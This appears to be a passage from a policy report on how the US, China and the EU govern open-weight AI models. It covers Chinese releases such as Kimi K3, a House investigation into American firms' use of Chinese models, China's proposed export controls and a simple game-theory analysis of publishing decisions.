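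The government did issue one security warning. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American firms on defending themselves, according to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry had already rejected such accusations in a July statement, translated by CSET, which also responded to American threats of sanctions. The warning may help Anthropic protect its models, but it does not stop anyone from using K3.

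### The House report on American users

The fullest American case for restrictions came from Congress. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says they examined where the models came from, how developers trained them and whether American companies had a good alternative.

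Airbnb told US lawmakers that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

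Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Spending figures therefore miss most of this use. Airbnb, an American firm, benefits from Alibaba's work training Qwen without paying for it, and Alibaba cannot threaten to cut off access to the version Airbnb already has.

In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the danger of Chinese models to that of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

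The comparison works better for the cost of replacement than for the risk of spying. Network equipment usually needs its maker's updates and support for years, but a copy of Qwen on an American server needs no connection to Alibaba. The committees accept that running it there greatly reduces the risk of data going to China. A remaining worry is that a model may behave differently in situations that ordinary tests do not cover. Testing a fixed file can reduce that worry but not remove it.

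According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions would not affect Airbnb's customer service unless Airbnb used the same system for a federal contract.

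These measures address dependence much better than misuse. Even if a power company is barred from using a Chinese model, an attacker can still use that model against it. The House Homeland Security Committee gives an example of misuse, a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports attributed them to an attacker who used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. If that is right, open models have already contributed to serious crime. But DeepSeek's models were not the strongest open ones at hacking, so a policy that blocked only the newest and most capable releases might not have prevented the attacks.

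The first group of recommendations, to build an American alternative, amounts to a catch-up strategy for the United States. The chairmen found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley that this is the report's important point. He thinks China, which is weaker at the frontier, is using state money and policy to make the world depend on its open models and to eliminate competition.

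### Beijing's talks with developers

China's commerce ministry had been discussing its own limits before K3 appeared. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people told Reuters that the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models, and might apply only to future models. One source also described a proposal to make leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law.

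Several events had made Beijing more protective. In April, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials also feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese interests. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said China might come to share the American view that such models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

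Chinese legal scholars have suggested how a restriction could work. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers of basic technology would file a notice, while those with strategic or frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

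Chen's scheme resembles the one in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would also let developers publish some models and require them to withhold others, depending on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. But Chen's top tier depends on national security, which can cover much more than safety. A state could withhold a harmless model because it was commercially or militarily valuable.

### What Xi Jinping said

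On 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes him urging delegates to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some observers concluded that he had settled the matter in favour of open releases.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees. His *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that openness was only the first of four points in the speech. The second called for stronger awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI, and Xi ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 Chinese plan, before large language models existed, so it means more than publishing weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source,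 but not all* also argues that Xi did not specifically endorse open models, and predicts a mix of open and closed ones.

Later events fit Webster's reading better than they fit an unconditional endorsement. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech, one day ahead of schedule, and in October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI.

### Why Beijing has allowed the releases

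Open models bring China several benefits that would be hard to get from closed ones. Webster lists favourable attention, users around the world, possible business for Chinese cloud companies, and cheap competition for the American companies that benefit from Washington's chip controls. A Chinese official put total downloads of the country's open models at more than 10 billion in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but the official's statement shows that officials regard foreign adoption as an achievement.

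Published weights may also help Chinese chip makers, who can adapt their chips and software to the best domestic models. This weakens the advantage Nvidia gets from developers' familiarity with its software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes how cheap models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, where they generate data that can improve later models.

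Open weights can be a public good in the economist's sense and still benefit China diplomatically. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which promises developing countries help with AI. The law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, calls open weights a "digital public good" and expects countries that adopt them to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

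Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights improve China's own security, because banks, ministries and the army can run a model offline on confidential data without fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. That explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but a developer could give them the files under contract without publishing anything. The argument for worldwide release therefore depends much more on chips, influence and outside improvements.

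Beijing's support is substantial but conditional. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government help contributed greatly to the success of Chinese open models, though it was not the only cause, and that this help is not certain to continue.

### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster considers three kinds of risk. The first is the political risk that dissidents might use open models against the Communist Party. He thinks this is unlikely to trigger a ban, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people, and the strongest models need expensive hardware.

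Webster takes hacking more seriously. A Chinese model that helped criminals cause a disaster could damage China's systems and its reputation. But Chinese networks were already vulnerable to American spies, and besides a model, an attacker needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China. Webster therefore expects officials to consider all of these factors, so a high score on a hacking test alone might not make them act.

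In an article published on 17 August, he asked what Beijing would do if an open model became as capable as Mythos. In late August, Beijing allowed Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3, which Anthropic later found comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Officials may not have known how capable the model was, but Z.ai had announced its hacking scores two weeks earlier and delayed publication on security grounds. The case suggests that Mythos-level hacking ability alone does not make Beijing stop a release, at least when the Americans already have something better.

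Webster's third risk is that a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A convincing demonstration of this might persuade China's leaders to intervene. Even then, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or strengthen a model's refusals. Refusals offer little protection once an attacker has the weights, but Webster argues that Chinese officials might consider such measures sufficient.

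Webster also thinks that being behind may make Beijing more comfortable with open releases. If advanced AI produces an unexpected danger, American developers will probably encounter it first, and Beijing can see the consequences before it allows the release of a similar Chinese model. Webster used the common estimate of a six-month lag, but K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on a general index when Moonshot published it, which would leave much less time to learn from an American accident. Catching up could therefore make Beijing more cautious, even if Chinese developers still wanted to publish.

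Webster also warns against assuming that the lack of a ban needs explaining. Foreign analysts may expect one because they assume Chinese leaders share their fears. He compares this to the years American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy.

### The export controls China proposed in October

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would therefore not cover weights that a developer has already published.

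According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), China's export restrictions would require licences only for future releases of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and developers that publish such models would qualify for automatic licences. The table summarises the treatment of other cases involving restricted AI technology, based on a ministry spokesperson's answers published by the news site ifeng.

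| What the Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API (a link between programs), app or website | No export licence |
| Installs a model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a model on other computers abroad | Ordinary export controls |
| Supplies a light version that runs on a user's device | No export licence |

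These rules would make some private deals harder than open release. Alibaba might need permission to install the closed Qwen4-Max in a German bank's data centre, but it would get an automatic licence if it published the weights, and the bank could then download the model. The proposal might therefore encourage openness among companies that want customers to run models locally, but it would not discourage a company from staying closed and selling access online.

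The size limit is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, are both over the limit, but GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than K3, has only 320 billion. Other entries in the catalogue could cover such a model. The ministries want to restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code. If officials decided that a model able to write working exploits belonged in the banned category, it could not get an automatic licence.

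AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. But an automatic licence requires an application, so the government learns who is publishing what. Officials could later make approval discretionary without building a new system. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but "is making clear that it can".

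The public consultation closed on 15 November. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, including sales of ownership and licences for use abroad. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal and published its weights on schedule in November. It also reduced the model's hacking capabilities, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Government pressure could explain these reductions, since the ministry had consulted major companies beforehand, but both companies could also have been responding to the alarm over GLM-5.3.

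### How the two states' interests fit together

If open models are a public good, each government has a reason to let the other supply them. Suppose an open model is worth 5 units to each country's firms and researchers, and publishing it costs the supplying country 3 units, including the cost of training and the income its closed developers lose. If neither country has other interests at stake, the publisher gains 2 units and its rival gains 5.

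Now suppose that supplying the world's open models also brings influence. A country that supplies them alone gains 4 from this influence, and its rival loses 4. If both publish, the influence cancels out. Finally, suppose the model is dangerous and causes 7 units of harm in each country, whoever publishes it.

| | No influence or harm | Influence | Influence and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
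| One publishes | Publisher 2, rival 5 | Publisher 6, rival 1 | Publisher −1, rival −6 |
| Both publish | 2 each | 2 each | −5 each |

When influence is at stake, a country whose rival has published does better by publishing too, because its payoff is 2 instead of 1. The House chairmen reason roughly this way when they call for an American alternative. They want Airbnb to have good open models that do not come from China, rather than go without open models.

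When the model is also very harmful, both countries would be best off if neither published. But once one has published, the other suffers the harm whether or not it publishes too, so stopping alone gives it no protection, while publishing can at least reduce its rival's influence. An agreement could help both if each could check that the other's developers complied, and published weights are at least easy to detect. According to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September. This falls far short of an agreement on weights, but it gives them somewhere to discuss one.

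On the catch-up view, publishing costs China little while foreign customers would not pay much for its closed models. If a Chinese company had the best model in the world, the income lost by publishing it might raise that cost from 3 to 10. Even as sole supplier, with influence worth 4 and no harm, China's net payoff would then be −1, so Beijing would have reason to prefer a closed model sold through a website. The October proposal would let Chinese companies sell access that way without an export licence.

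China is still far from that position in computing power. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors China had only 5% as much as the United States. The timing also counts against the catch-up view, because Beijing discussed limits in the summer, while its developers were clearly behind. Fear of hacking and of losing sensitive technology explains those talks better than a lead does. Both views also simplify by treating each country as one decision-maker. Companies make the releases, and Alibaba closed its flagship in November even though an open release would have qualified for an automatic licence under the proposal.

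### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act makes open release easier for ordinary models but not much easier for frontier ones. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation required of other developers, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then also has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

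Training K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the rough estimate in the section on funding, which would put it over the threshold. That estimate relies on a guess about its training data. The Act does not forbid publishing such a model. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, but a recall would have little effect on weights that thousands of people had already copied.

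### What governments can stop after publication

In June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every user, The Straits Times reported. The government lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. No government could cut off access to Kimi K3 this way, so the episode gives companies in Paris or Jakarta a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

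American law has also treated open and closed models differently. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That is a fair description of its position towards users abroad, but it is too broad if it includes use inside the United States, because the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers.

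A government can still restrict businesses within its reach. It can forbid its own agencies and contractors to use a model, make cloud providers stop selling it, or require products to disclose which models they contain. It can also block a host's payments to the developer, which would hurt Moonshot more than a developer that publishes under the MIT licence and collects no fees. Such rules work best on large, visible companies. They would probably reduce ordinary use considerably, including use by defenders such as Hugging Face.

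Criminals and hostile governments would be much harder to reach because they can run private copies. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues more generally that export controls can buy time but cannot determine who leads in AI once developers in many countries are adapting one another's models.

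Either government can still stop its own developers from publishing the next model. If Beijing did so, businesses abroad could keep using K3.1 Pro while American and European developers tried to produce a successor. Software makers would also have time to repair the flaws that existing models can find, but attackers could keep using the old weights against any machine whose owner had not installed the repairs.
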